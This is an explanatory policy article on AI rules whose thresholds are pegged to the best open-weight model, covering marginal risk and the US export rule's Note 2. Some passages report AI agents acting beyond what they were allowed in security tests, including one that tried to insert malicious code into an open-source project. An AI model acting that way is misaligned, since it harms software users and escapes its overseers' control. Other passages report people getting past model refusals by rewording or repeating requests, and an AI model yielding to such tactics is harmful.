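# Setting AI restrictions by comparison with the best open-weight model

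## What a pegged rule is and how it works

Many laws and proposals on artificial intelligence apply only to models above some threshold, which is meant to pick out the most capable ones. Legislators have mostly set the threshold at a fixed amount of computing power. A pegged rule sets it at the capability of the best model that anyone can already download. When a developer releases a stronger downloadable model, the threshold rises, and the rule stops covering some models without any decision by a regulator.

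The reasoning is that restricting one model does little good while an equally capable one is free on the internet. The US government put a rule of this type into its export regulations in January 2025. How such a rule works in practice depends on a few technical choices and on how fast downloadable models improve.

### Open and closed models

An AI model uses a very long series of numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a typed question, into an output. Developers set these numbers by training the model on many examples, which is the expensive part. After that, anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model.

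An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers use the model through a website or a programming interface. Developers can also choose an arrangement in between, such as giving weights only to vetted researchers or releasing a model's components in stages, as NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, noted in its 2024 report on open weights. A pegged rule is based on what anyone can get, so a model that only vetted researchers hold would not normally change the threshold.

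A developer can switch off a closed model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes one case. In June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers worldwide.

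Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. A hosting site can take the file down, but those who already have it can pass it on by other means. Mistral AI, for example, released its model Mixtral 8x7b through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. Users can also strip out a downloaded model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means retraining it on a little new data. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a July 2026 company statement that "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". Very large models, however, tend to run in commercial data centres, and NTIA expected size and heavy use to affect how well legal tools such as takedown requests work. A government might therefore make the biggest open models harder to use at scale, though it could not get the copies back.

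### Fixed and pegged thresholds

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a set value and gives more regulatory scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. The quantity is usually training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The report's example is 10^26 operations. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold at that level, while the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25. The quantity can also be money. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, set a threshold of $100 million in training cost.

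All of these are fixed thresholds, which change only when someone amends the rule, while models keep growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) starts from estimates that about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 operations in April 2025 and two exceeded 10^26. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above the lower threshold (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above the higher one (45 to 148). The number of newly covered models also rises each year in the forecast. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a threshold that catches only the leading laboratories today will in time catch smaller firms, some of which may be unable to comply.

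A moving threshold avoids that. Kumar and Manning also modelled a threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with little trend, although the 90% intervals are wide (roughly 6 to 35). Their threshold follows the largest training run by any developer, open or closed. The forecast is therefore good evidence about moving thresholds in general, but it doesn't estimate how many models a pegged rule would cover.

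Kumar and Manning point out that whether a moving line is the better choice depends on where the danger comes from. If a model becomes dangerous once it passes some absolute level, a moving line stops being effective when it rises past that level. But a fixed line ends up regulating models that no longer matter if the danger comes from a model being ahead of what everybody else has. A pegged rule is based on the assumption that the danger is of this second kind, specifically marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible.

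*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) separates the question of where a threshold should be at a given time from the question of why, when and how to update it. A regulator who adopts a pegged rule settles the second question in advance but gives up much of the control over the first, because the threshold then depends on what developers choose to publish.

### The rule as a formula

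Let c be the measured capability of the model in question. Let B(t), the baseline, be the highest score on the same measure among all open-weight models published by time t. Let m, the margin, be the amount by which a model may exceed the baseline before the rule applies. The rule restricts the model at time t if

c > B(t) + m

With a margin of zero, a model that only equals the best open one is unrestricted. Nobody can recall published weights, so the pool of open models only grows, and B(t) cannot fall unless someone corrects a wrong measurement. The left-hand side can also change, because further training raises a model's c and may bring it back under the rule after it had dropped out.

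To apply the formula, a regulator first has to choose a measure. It could be an index that averages many tests, a narrower score for something like hacking skill, or training compute as a stand-in for capability. The choice matters because open models lag further behind on some measures than on others. *Open-weight models*, a page of measurements by the research group Epoch AI, gives a lag of four months on a general index in May 2026 and of six to seven months on cyber capabilities in October. With lags like those, a closed model could stay restricted under the cyber score for two or three months after the general index would have freed it. A rule that uses several measures also has to specify whether exceeding the baseline on one of them is enough to restrict a model.

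Then someone must find the best open-weight model on that measure. The list of candidates depends on what counts as open, and the strongest may be a version that a third party has fine-tuned and the original developer has never tested. Developers can test a closed model before they launch it, so they can know c in advance, but the regulator may learn of a higher baseline only after the open model is out. NTIA faced a related problem, because research on released models provides a baseline but cannot measure in advance what a future release will add.

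The comparison is fair only if both models are tested under the same conditions, with the same tests, tools and time. Even then, the scores contain some error. If a score can be off by two points in either direction, a closed model at 100 and an open one at 99 are in practice tied, and with a margin of zero, noise would determine whether the closed model is subject to the rule's duties. A margin allows for this error and also gives firms some room ahead of the open models before any duty begins.

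The duty that applies when a model crosses the line is a separate choice. It might be an export licence, a security standard for storing the weights, or safety tests before launch. With a continuing duty such as a licence, the date the restriction lapses matters to the developer, who can sell freely from then on. With a one-off duty such as pre-launch testing, the lapse date hardly matters once the tests are over, and whether tests are required depends on the baseline on launch day. A developer close to the line can therefore avoid the tests by waiting for the baseline to rise.

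The baseline also needs updating. In principle, B(t) changes as soon as somebody uploads a better model, but firms can hardly plan around a baseline that may change overnight. Kumar and Manning outline a workable cycle for their own moving threshold, in which the regulator notes the largest existing model at the start of a three-month period and judges every model trained during that period against it. The same cycle would suit a pegged rule, although the official baseline could lag the real one by up to three months.

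### Three forms of rule that are easy to confuse

A pegged exemption frees closed models weaker than the best open-weight model from a duty or licence. The US export rule of January 2025 is the standard example. According to the law firm alert Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), the rule controlled the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, and excluded published weights along with any closed model less powerful than the most powerful open one. Another law firm, Thompson Hine (2025), spells out that the exclusion held even for closed models above 10^26. So the rule joined a fixed threshold to a peg, and a model had to fail both tests before anyone needed a licence. In that design the peg can only take models out of the rule. It can never bring in a model that the fixed threshold has missed. (The Bureau of Industry and Security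 (2025), which issued the rule, later listed a plan to rescind it.)

A release cap applies the same comparison to the publication of weights, which it permits or eases only up to the level of models that are already open. NTIA reasoned similarly when it wrote that a government considering restrictions on future open models should look at whether they would present substantially greater marginal risks or benefits than existing open models. The word "substantially" serves as the margin. NTIA also warned that the existence of one unsafe open model does not make it wise to distribute another. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explicitly proposes basing decisions about openness on demonstrated safety and contextual risk instead of precedent, so a developer could not justify a release merely by pointing to a rival's.

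The remaining form ties the line to the most advanced model of any kind, open or closed. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) notes that one common definition of "frontier AI" covers models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones, so the boundary moves as models improve. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses a definition with a time limit, covering models and systems "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art". It compares this with the definition used by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which covers a model that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least twelve months. In a post on X, Amodei described a similar policy that would modulate the pace of the very best models and leave those who are catching up unconstrained.

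In the formula, these definitions replace B(t) with the score of the best model of any kind, or of the best model from a year ago. The two kinds of line can coincide for a while. If open models trail closed ones by exactly four months, the baseline equals the closed frontier of four months earlier, and a rule with a pegged exemption and no margin covers the same closed models as a rule for everything less than four months behind the best. The lines diverge when the gap changes. If the leading open developers stop publishing models, the pegged line stays fixed while a line tied to the most advanced model keeps rising.

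Much of the confusion about pegged rules comes from rules that exempt open-weight models without comparing other models to them. In August 2026 the White House showed AI companies a framework for testing new models before release. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Yicai, 2026), citing the news agency Xinhua, reports that the framework covers only closed American models that show "state-of-the-art" cyber capabilities on benchmarks, and excludes American open-weight models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) adds that the review is voluntary and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, so outsiders cannot check what "state-of-the-art" refers to. As reported, the framework exempts open models from a rule about the most advanced models, but it is not a pegged exemption because a strong new open model would not free any closed model from review.

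Another option is a fixed threshold. Anthropic's July statement calls for mandatory safety testing of "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed". If "sufficiently capable" means a set level of capability, the threshold stays the same even when an equally strong open model is released.

### A worked example

Suppose a closed model scores 100 on the chosen measure, the best open-weight model scores 94, and the best open-weight score rises by one point a month. With no margin, the rule restricts the closed model until the best open-weight score reaches 100, which takes six months. With a margin of 3, the restriction ends when that score reaches 97, which takes three months. A fixed threshold of 90 restricts both models from the start until someone amends it, although the restriction on the open model is much harder to enforce against people who already have copies than against the developer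 and commercial hosts.

In general the restriction lasts for the initial lead minus the margin, divided by the monthly gain of the open frontier. The pace of open models therefore matters as much as anything the regulator writes down:

| Open frontier's gain per month | Restriction lapses, no margin | Restriction lapses, margin of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | never | never |
| 0.5 points | after 12 months | after 6 months |
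| 1 point | after 6 months | after 3 months |
| 2 points | after 3 months | after 6 weeks |

The four-month lag Epoch AI reported in May 2026 corresponded to eight points on its index, or about two points a month. If the open frontier kept up that pace, a closed model with an eight-point lead would stay restricted for four months with no margin, or two and a half months with a three-point margin.

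Open models improve through separate releases rather than by a steady point a month. Suppose developers release a model four points better every four months, the same average pace. The baseline then stays at 94 until month four, at 98 until month eight, and at 102 after that. The closed model is now freed from restrictions in month eight with no margin and in month four with a margin of 3, instead of months six and three. Updating the baseline slowly has a similar effect. If open models improved smoothly but the regulator revised the baseline only every six months, the closed model would be freed in month six with or without the margin of 3, so the margin would not help the developer.

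The closed developer also keeps releasing better models. If they improve by one point a month, as open models do, each starts six points above the baseline and spends six months under the rule, so the rule always covers about half a year's worth of closed models. If they improve by two points a month while open models still gain one, the lead grows. A closed model launched in month six would score 112 against a baseline of 100 and would stay under the rule for a year.

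The other two forms produce different results with the same numbers. Under a rule that covers any model within five points of the most advanced one, the closed model at 100 stays covered until some developer's model scores above 105. That developer may well be the closed model's own maker, which can release an old model from the rule by launching a better one. The closed model would stay covered even if an open model improved from 94 to 100. The open model would itself become covered when it reached 95, unless the rule exempted open weights.

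Suppose the best open model scores 94 and a developer wants to publish the weights of a model that scores 96. A release cap with no margin forbids this. With a margin of 3, the cap allows it, and publication raises the baseline to 96 and the cap to 99. A closed model that is freed from restrictions under a pegged exemption does not raise the baseline, because its weights stay private. Under a release cap with no margin, the baseline could rise above 94 only if a developer who was not covered by the cap, or who ignored it, published a stronger model.

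## The argument from availability

The case for a pegged rule starts from what a person who wants to do harm can already get. In its simplest form it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone can already download a model at the baseline, including people who want to misuse it.
2. A closed model that is no stronger therefore adds little to what those people can do.
3. Restricting that closed model has costs for its developer and its honest users.
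4. So restrictions should begin above the baseline.

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young, not very skilled hacker in Addis Ababa who attacked at least 14 companies with help from two closed models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Uren argues that by June 2026 the hacker could have had the same level of automation from Qwen 3.6, a model that runs on local hardware. Uren concludes that governments should put less effort into export bans and guardrails and more into securing computer systems.

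That goes further than a pegged rule, which still restricts a model while it leads. *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door* (2026) is closer to the pegged position, arguing that limiting access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview works only while that model keeps a meaningful lead over the best open-weight alternative.

### Marginal risk, from 2024 to 2026

The second premise is a claim about marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to intentional misuse, considering the risk that open models add beyond that of closed models and older technology such as web search. A pegged exemption relies on the reverse comparison, which is how much risk a closed model adds when open models are already available.

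Their framework has six steps. An analyst names the threat and who would carry it out, describes the risk that exists without open models, and describes the defences that exist without them. The analyst then presents the evidence that open models add to the risk, estimates how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies, on subjects from phishing to bioweapons, against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six.

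They also worked through two threats themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because users could fine-tune open image models on a specific person, strip out the safeguards and run the result on a laptop. One model can therefore add almost nothing to one danger and a lot to another, which complicates any rule that measures the baseline with a single score.

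In July 2024 NTIA based its advice to the President on the same idea. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater for open models than for closed ones, greater than the risk from smaller models and from technologies such as search engines, and additional to the risk from weights already published. NTIA found marginal risks hard to assess with the evidence then available. In its *Recommendations*, it concluded that the evidence justified neither restricting open weights nor promising never to restrict them. It advised the government to monitor the risks and consider intervening if marginal risks came to substantially outweigh marginal benefits.

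NTIA also wanted audits of closed models, especially those more capable than the advanced open ones. This is close to a pegged rule, but the justification is different. The government would examine the leading models to learn what everybody would soon be able to download.

The evidence has since changed most for hacking. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the discovery of software flaws with open models. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". It added that the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness.

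The evidence on biology is thinner. NTIA wrote in 2024 that no model, open or closed, gave more help with biological or chemical weapons than the internet did. A year later OpenAI tested its open model gpt-oss-120b on the practical know-how and troubleshooting that such work requires. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model, and the best models came within five points of the estimate for human experts. The scores suggest that open models were no longer far behind closed ones, though they don't show that a model could help someone make a weapon.

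Low marginal risk therefore means something different now. In 2024 an open model could have low marginal risk because it added little to the harm people could already do with older tools. A closed model in 2026 may have low marginal risk because an equally dangerous model is already on thousands of hard drives. A pegged exemption treats both cases the same way, though only the first is reassuring.

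How much open-weight models add is still disputed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls it unclear, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) criticizes most evaluations for still making no systematic comparison with existing tools and models.

### Is a downloadable model a usable one?

The weights may be free to download, but running them costs money. *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* reports a rough estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that serving a model on the scale of Mythos, which he put at about 8 trillion parameters, would take on the order of 100 high-end Nvidia chips and about $10,000 a day. Lambert offered these figures only as an illustration. They describe a serious deployment, and a person attacking one target needs less. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, and *The Mythos Gate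 vs the DeepSeek Door* argues that a security team can run it on a single machine with a lot of memory.

Many users don't need their own hardware, because a hosting company runs the open model for them. The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports that in May 2026, customers of the model marketplace OpenRouter used the top Chinese labs' systems about as much as the top American ones. In June their use of Chinese models tripled. Hosting removes most of the hardware problem but brings back some oversight, because, as Kapoor and colleagues note, a dedicated host knows which models its customers run and might agree to monitor them.

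Price is no longer much of an obstacle either. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran models through a simulated attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open model GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). A full-length run cost roughly $85 with Opus and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far, cost $1.19. Safeguards were hardly a barrier, since the testers got past V4-Pro's refusals by asking again a few times.

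A threat analyst told Axios (*AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*, 2026) that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT because open models require considerable technical expertise and computing resources. But skilled users can get more out of open models than a test of any single one suggests. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* describes how two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, achieved results comparable to Mythos's on the same code by running several older open models in parallel.

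The first premise is close to true for a competent group and less true for a lone amateur. Cheap hosting is narrowing that difference, but a regulator who takes "available" to mean "usable by anyone" will set the baseline too high for amateurs, the people a restriction is most likely to stop.

### When an equal model still adds risk

A closed model may add to misuse even when an equally capable open model is usable. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined a related question: whether a company can relax its safeguards without adding to misuse when a rival's equally capable model lacks them. They argued that this would require bad actors to know about the riskier model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. They thought the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely, and noted that switching from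 a closed model to an open one in particular might be difficult.

Suppose 100 people would misuse a certain closed model, and 95 of them would turn to an open one if they lost access. The restriction then stops at most five. Stopping five email scammers is too little to justify a burdensome rule, but stopping five people who are trying to make a pathogen might justify almost any burden. The argument from availability depends more on the share who would switch than on anything else, and no source gives a real figure for it.

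A closed model's developer can monitor its users, which is a point in favour of exempting the model. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* reviews a period in which Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity, about two thirds of which had used the model to write malware. Anthropic could not have seen this activity if those people had used open weights, so pushing misusers off closed services could make them harder to catch. But this monitoring is far from reliable. In the case Uren describes, the hacker ran more than 1,000 sessions, and the two closed models flagged ten policy violations between them. He got past those flags by rewording his requests and insisting that he had permission.

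A misuser with access to both models can give each part of a job to whichever model is better at it or more willing to do it. Two models with the same overall score may have quite different strengths, so comparing their scores doesn't show what they can do together.

### Harm that needs no misuser

The argument is strongest when applied to theft. A thief who steals a closed model's weights gains little if an equally good model is free to download, so a costly security standard for those weights protects little except the developer's business. The argument applies in much the same way to export licences, which are meant to keep a capability out of foreign hands. In both cases, someone who wants the capability can get it another way.

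Accidents are different because the harm depends on how many people use the chatbot. If it gives dangerous medical advice or worsens someone's mental illness, a downloadable model that would have given equally bad advice doesn't protect the victims. Williams and colleagues expect these harms to grow with the number of exposed users, whatever rival models do.

They see even less reason to think that total risk stays constant when a model may act against its developer's wishes. They point out that if one model carries a 1% chance of a loss-of-control event, two could double it. With ten such models and independent risks, the chance of at least one event is about 9.6%, whether or not one of the ten has public weights. That figure would be lower if the models shared a flaw and so tended to fail together, and higher if they helped each other escape.

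In 2026 AISI found 19 instances of unsanctioned action by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol during its cyber tests. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that in the most serious one, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. AISI knew of no real-world harm. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and keys. A model below the baseline might also be able to reach real systems this way.

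These incidents happened in testing, with no criminal involved. The argument also fails to address a developer's internal use of a model, which may run for months with access to the company's code before any customer sees it. Whether outsiders can download a similar model doesn't affect what this one does inside the company. Most of the literature on availability explicitly excludes such risks. Kapoor and colleagues, for example, excluded AI takeover from their analysis in a footnote. A regulator could therefore use the argument to justify exempting a weaker closed model from an export licence, but not from tests for accidents or autonomous behaviour.

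### What a restriction costs

The third premise is easy to defend when the restriction amounts to a ban. A June 2026 licence requirement led Anthropic to switch off two models for all its customers. The requirement lasted until June 30, when the Commerce Department lifted the ban on Fable after Anthropic adjusted its protections.

Restrictions also hinder defenders. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* discusses an incident in which the attacking side had switched off its model's restrictions while the victim could respond only with restricted tools. The law firm argues that if attackers can remove the limits, limiting the defender's tools adds almost no safety and still does some harm. Martin reports that Dave Chismon of the NCSC sees a broader imbalance, in which defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. That imbalance weakens an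 assumption behind Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 finding of low cyber risk, which was that defenders would keep better access to the best tools.

The premise is much weaker for light duties. A week of testing or a published safety report costs a large developer little, so it may be worth requiring even if it prevents only a little harm. Even if restricting a model that only matches the best open-weight one does little good, that justifies leaving it alone only if the cost of the restriction outweighs the good. For many duties, nobody has shown that it does.

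### Time for defenders

The premises so far explain why a model at or below the baseline might go unrestricted, but not why a model above it should be restricted when open models will catch up within months. The usual answer is that the delay is useful in itself.

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner made this case in April 2025 in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, which distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target concerns the most advanced models at any given time, which are always expensive to build and therefore few. A fixed-capability target concerns a set level of ability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox. Reaching a set level quickly becomes cheaper after somebody first does it, and within a couple of years a gaming chip can often do what once required a world-class computing cluster. A government that tried to keep such an ability out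 of circulation permanently would have to watch a growing number of people and would become less successful over time.

Toner proposes treating the time before a new ability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", when society knows what bad actors will soon be able to do and can prepare. Her examples, which she presents as a non-expert's sketch, include helping operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. Governments can lengthen the buffer by imposing limited delays on the ability's spread or by forecasting the ability earlier. A pegged rule, which Toner did not propose, would produce roughly the delay she favours, since it holds back a new ability until open models have it too.

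She warns that the buffer may be too short, or that someone may find a technique that suddenly makes models already available much better at hacking. She also excludes AI takeover from the argument, because people have long experience of adapting to the misuse of new tools but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

AISI measured a buffer of 4 to 7 months for cyber skills in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander regards about six months as enough for aligned closed models to warn of dangerous open ones and help people prepare. For hacking, he would even wait for a first, limited disaster to move governments to act. He admits that this is riskier for bioterrorism, which is so rare that AI might go from slightly useful to enormously useful before anyone tries it.

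Defenders have used the time, though unevenly. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations before any wider release so they could find and fix flaws in their software. According to *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door*, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched when Anthropic described the results. Software makers then issued patches at record rates over the summer, Martin reports, and by late September there had been no comparable rise in attacks. The rise in attacks that the NCSC reported in November came through familiar weaknesses. Advance warning seems to help defenders who act on it, but a few months is a short time for the rest to prepare.

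*America should not imprison frontier AI*, published in The Economist in July 2026, draws a different lesson. It accepts that Chinese developers may need longer than usual to match Mythos, since they have fewer chips and American labs are making it harder to train on their models' outputs. But it argues that this "buys months, or a year at most", while a large gap opens between the models the public can use and those that a few insiders have. It also argues that societies adapt best to gradual improvement, and that if regulators held back several generations of models, the few with access would gain great power and the eventual release would cause chaos.

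The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Toner rejects indefinite restriction, and The Economist endorses an evaluation period followed by staggered release to trusted institutions. They disagree about whether people adapt to a capability mainly by preparing for it beforehand or through experience with it. Software patching fits Toner's view, because an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, so the fix should come first. AI's changes to ordinary work fit The Economist's view better, since people can hardly prepare for them with a model they are not allowed to use.

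The Economist's warning about several generations of models being held back also applies less to a pegged rule than to a permanent block. Under the peg, the public is behind by at most the gap between the best closed and open-weight models, plus any delay in updating the baseline. If open developers stalled or stopped publishing, the gap would grow and the warning would apply in full.

### The case for absolute limits

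Supporters of a fixed limit on dangerous capabilities can accept much of this argument and still reject its conclusion, because a danger does not become smaller when many people have access to it. NTIA relied on marginal risk but still refused to treat one unsafe open model as a justification for another.

Williams and colleagues put the argument in its strongest form with an analogy from liability law. A worker spends a career in five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two of them is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company can truthfully say that its precautions would have made no difference, because the other four took none. If every company reasons this way, nobody protects the worker, so courts in some jurisdictions would hold each of them liable. AI developers can reason the same way when closed developers point to the open model and open developers point to the closed ones. In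 *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) justified OpenAI's release of gpt-oss partly by its small marginal risk compared with existing models. But they also urged developers to consider absolute risk, because a series of small steps could reach a dangerous level.

European transport regulation has a principle that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that this resembles marginal risk. But the transport principle takes the best existing practice as its minimum, while the best open-weight model becomes the baseline because it is the most capable, whether or not anyone has judged it safe.

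Timing makes this worse, because a pegged exemption lifts restrictions just when the danger has become real. If an open-weight model appears that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, every closed model of equal or lesser ability drops out of the rule at the next update. Supporters of the peg can correctly reply that restricting the closed models wouldn't remove the open one, but this treats the open model's availability as fixed. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* argues that any reason a government has to supervise safety controls on closed models applies equally to open ones. On that view, the right response to a dangerous open model is to limit its hosting and prevent the next such release, while keeping the safeguards on closed models, which amateurs find easiest to use.

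## Laws and proposals that use the comparison

The United States and the European Union have each written a pegged exemption. Both used it to lighten duties meant to keep others from obtaining a closed model's weights, which is the purpose the argument from availability supports best. The US version was a binding export regulation that officials abandoned two days before exporters had to comply, while the EU version is part of a voluntary code. In 2026 the US government restricted and reviewed advanced models by other means, and the closest thing to a new pegged rule was an idea under discussion.

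### What the US Diffusion rule controlled

The official text of the American rule is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which appeared in the Federal Register on January 15. Most of its 41 pages concern AI chips, but it also added entry 4E091 to the list of goods and technology that need an export licence.

The entry covers the weights of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company needed a licence to send such weights to any other country. The bureau (BIS) planned to refuse most applications, but it made an exception for 18 partners such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Companies based in those places or in the United States could usually receive the weights without a licence, even at many of their sites elsewhere, if they met certain security standards. BIS placed no new limits on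 apps and programming interfaces, so customers around the world could still use the models through them.

BIS used training compute as "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and offered to consider better measures as they appeared. It chose a threshold of 10^26 operations because it thought that controlling models trained with less would be ineffective, since they were already stored around the world and available from foreign sources. Government experts expected the next generation, trained with 10^26 operations, to make dangerous activities much easier. BIS therefore used availability both to set the fixed threshold and to decide how the line would move afterwards.

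### Why published weights stayed outside

A note to the entry excludes weights that have been published. US export regulations generally don't cover published software and technology, partly because the law protects some code as speech. BIS also excluded published weights because it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations and judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It thought they were weaker partly because they had used less computing power and partly because closed developers had better algorithms, which they kept to themselves.

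BIS also listed benefits of open weights. Small research groups could use them to study safety and build defences, small companies had built leading translation apps on them, and governments could examine the models for themselves. BIS concluded that "for now" these benefits outweighed the risks, and said the government would keep monitoring them.

That was a judgement about the models of early 2025, but the exclusion itself has no capability limit. A developer could have published a model far stronger than any existing open one without asking for a licence. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the amendments, includes data-centre guidelines that explicitly exempt the intentional publication of weights, data or code. Oddly, a company could have posted controlled weights online for everyone, even though BIS would probably have refused it a licence to send them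 to a single Brazilian laboratory.

BIS cited NTIA's report from six months earlier, which used the comparison more loosely. In the audits NTIA proposed, a closed model's lead over the open models was a reason to examine it more closely, but a weaker closed model could still face an audit.

### How the comparison worked

The rule states the comparison in two slightly different ways. The simpler version is in the preamble, the explanatory part before the legal text, where BIS wrote that it would not require a licence for closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model", as determined by the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. BIS reasoned that the exemption would reduce the cost to closed developers, and that anyone with bad intentions would have no incentive to divert a weaker closed model when a stronger open one was available worldwide.

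The binding version is Note 2 to entry 4E091, which requires a longer calculation:

1. Find the most advanced model that anyone has published.
2. Measure how capable it is on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks.
3. Estimate how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods.
4. Compare that number with the operations used to train the closed model. If the closed model used fewer, the entry does not cover it.

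The law therefore included the comparison itself, and the final step compared numbers of operations. The law used benchmark performance only to work out the number of operations on the open-weight side.

Let C be the number of operations used to train the closed model, and let N be the number from the third step. Leaving aside models derived from open ones, a closed model's weights needed a licence if

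C ≥ 10^26 and C ≥ N

The threshold was therefore the higher of 10^26 and N. *The Parting Blow*, an alert from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes this as letting the scale "float upwards" with published models. But the threshold could rise only once N passed 10^26. Since BIS knew of no open model trained with that much compute, tying the threshold to open models almost certainly had no effect when the rule came out.

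Using operations for the last step can give a different answer from comparing the models directly. The following cases use invented numbers:

| Operations needed to match the best open model (N) | Operations used for the closed model (C) | Closed model compared with the best open one | Result under the preamble | Result under Note 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | weaker | no licence | no licence |
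| 3 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | stronger, thanks to secret algorithms | licence | no licence |
| 3 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | weaker, because of inefficient training | no licence | licence |
| 5 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 | weaker, because the open developer was very efficient | no licence | licence |

The second case was quite likely. BIS itself had written that secret algorithms let closed developers get more capability from the same amount of compute. A developer with this advantage could have built a model stronger than every open one and still exported its weights freely once N had risen far enough.

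The last case would have hurt the developers that the exemption was supposed to help. Suppose an open developer finds a way to train with much less compute and publishes both the method and an excellent model. The model makes older closed models obsolete, but N stays low because training it took little compute. Those closed models would still need licences, even though a thief could download a better model. Note 2 has the effect described in the preamble only when open developers catch up by using more compute.

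Note 2 ends with a provision that the number of operations "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements", which BIS added to give exporters certainty. If N had reached 3 × 10^26 and a new training technique then achieved the same capability with fewer operations, N would not have fallen, and a closed model already exempted would have remained exempt. The provision would not have solved the problem in the last row of the table, where the more efficient method arrives together with the open model and N never rises.

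Note 2 also had no margin, because it exempted only models trained with fewer operations than N from the licence requirement. A closed model trained with exactly N operations still needed a licence. Exporters could classify their own models using official guidance or ask BIS to do it, but ArentFox Schiff warned that self-classification might cause problems, possibly severe ones.

### Fine-tuned open models

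Many companies train open-weight models further. BIS didn't want a little extra training to bring such a model under the entry, so the entry exempts a model derived from published weights unless the additional training exceeds 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of N, whichever is higher.

The preamble gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25. This is probably a mistake, because a quarter of 10^26 is 2.5 × 10^25, and with that figure the allowance starts to rise exactly when N passes the fixed threshold. The figure in the entry is the legally binding one.

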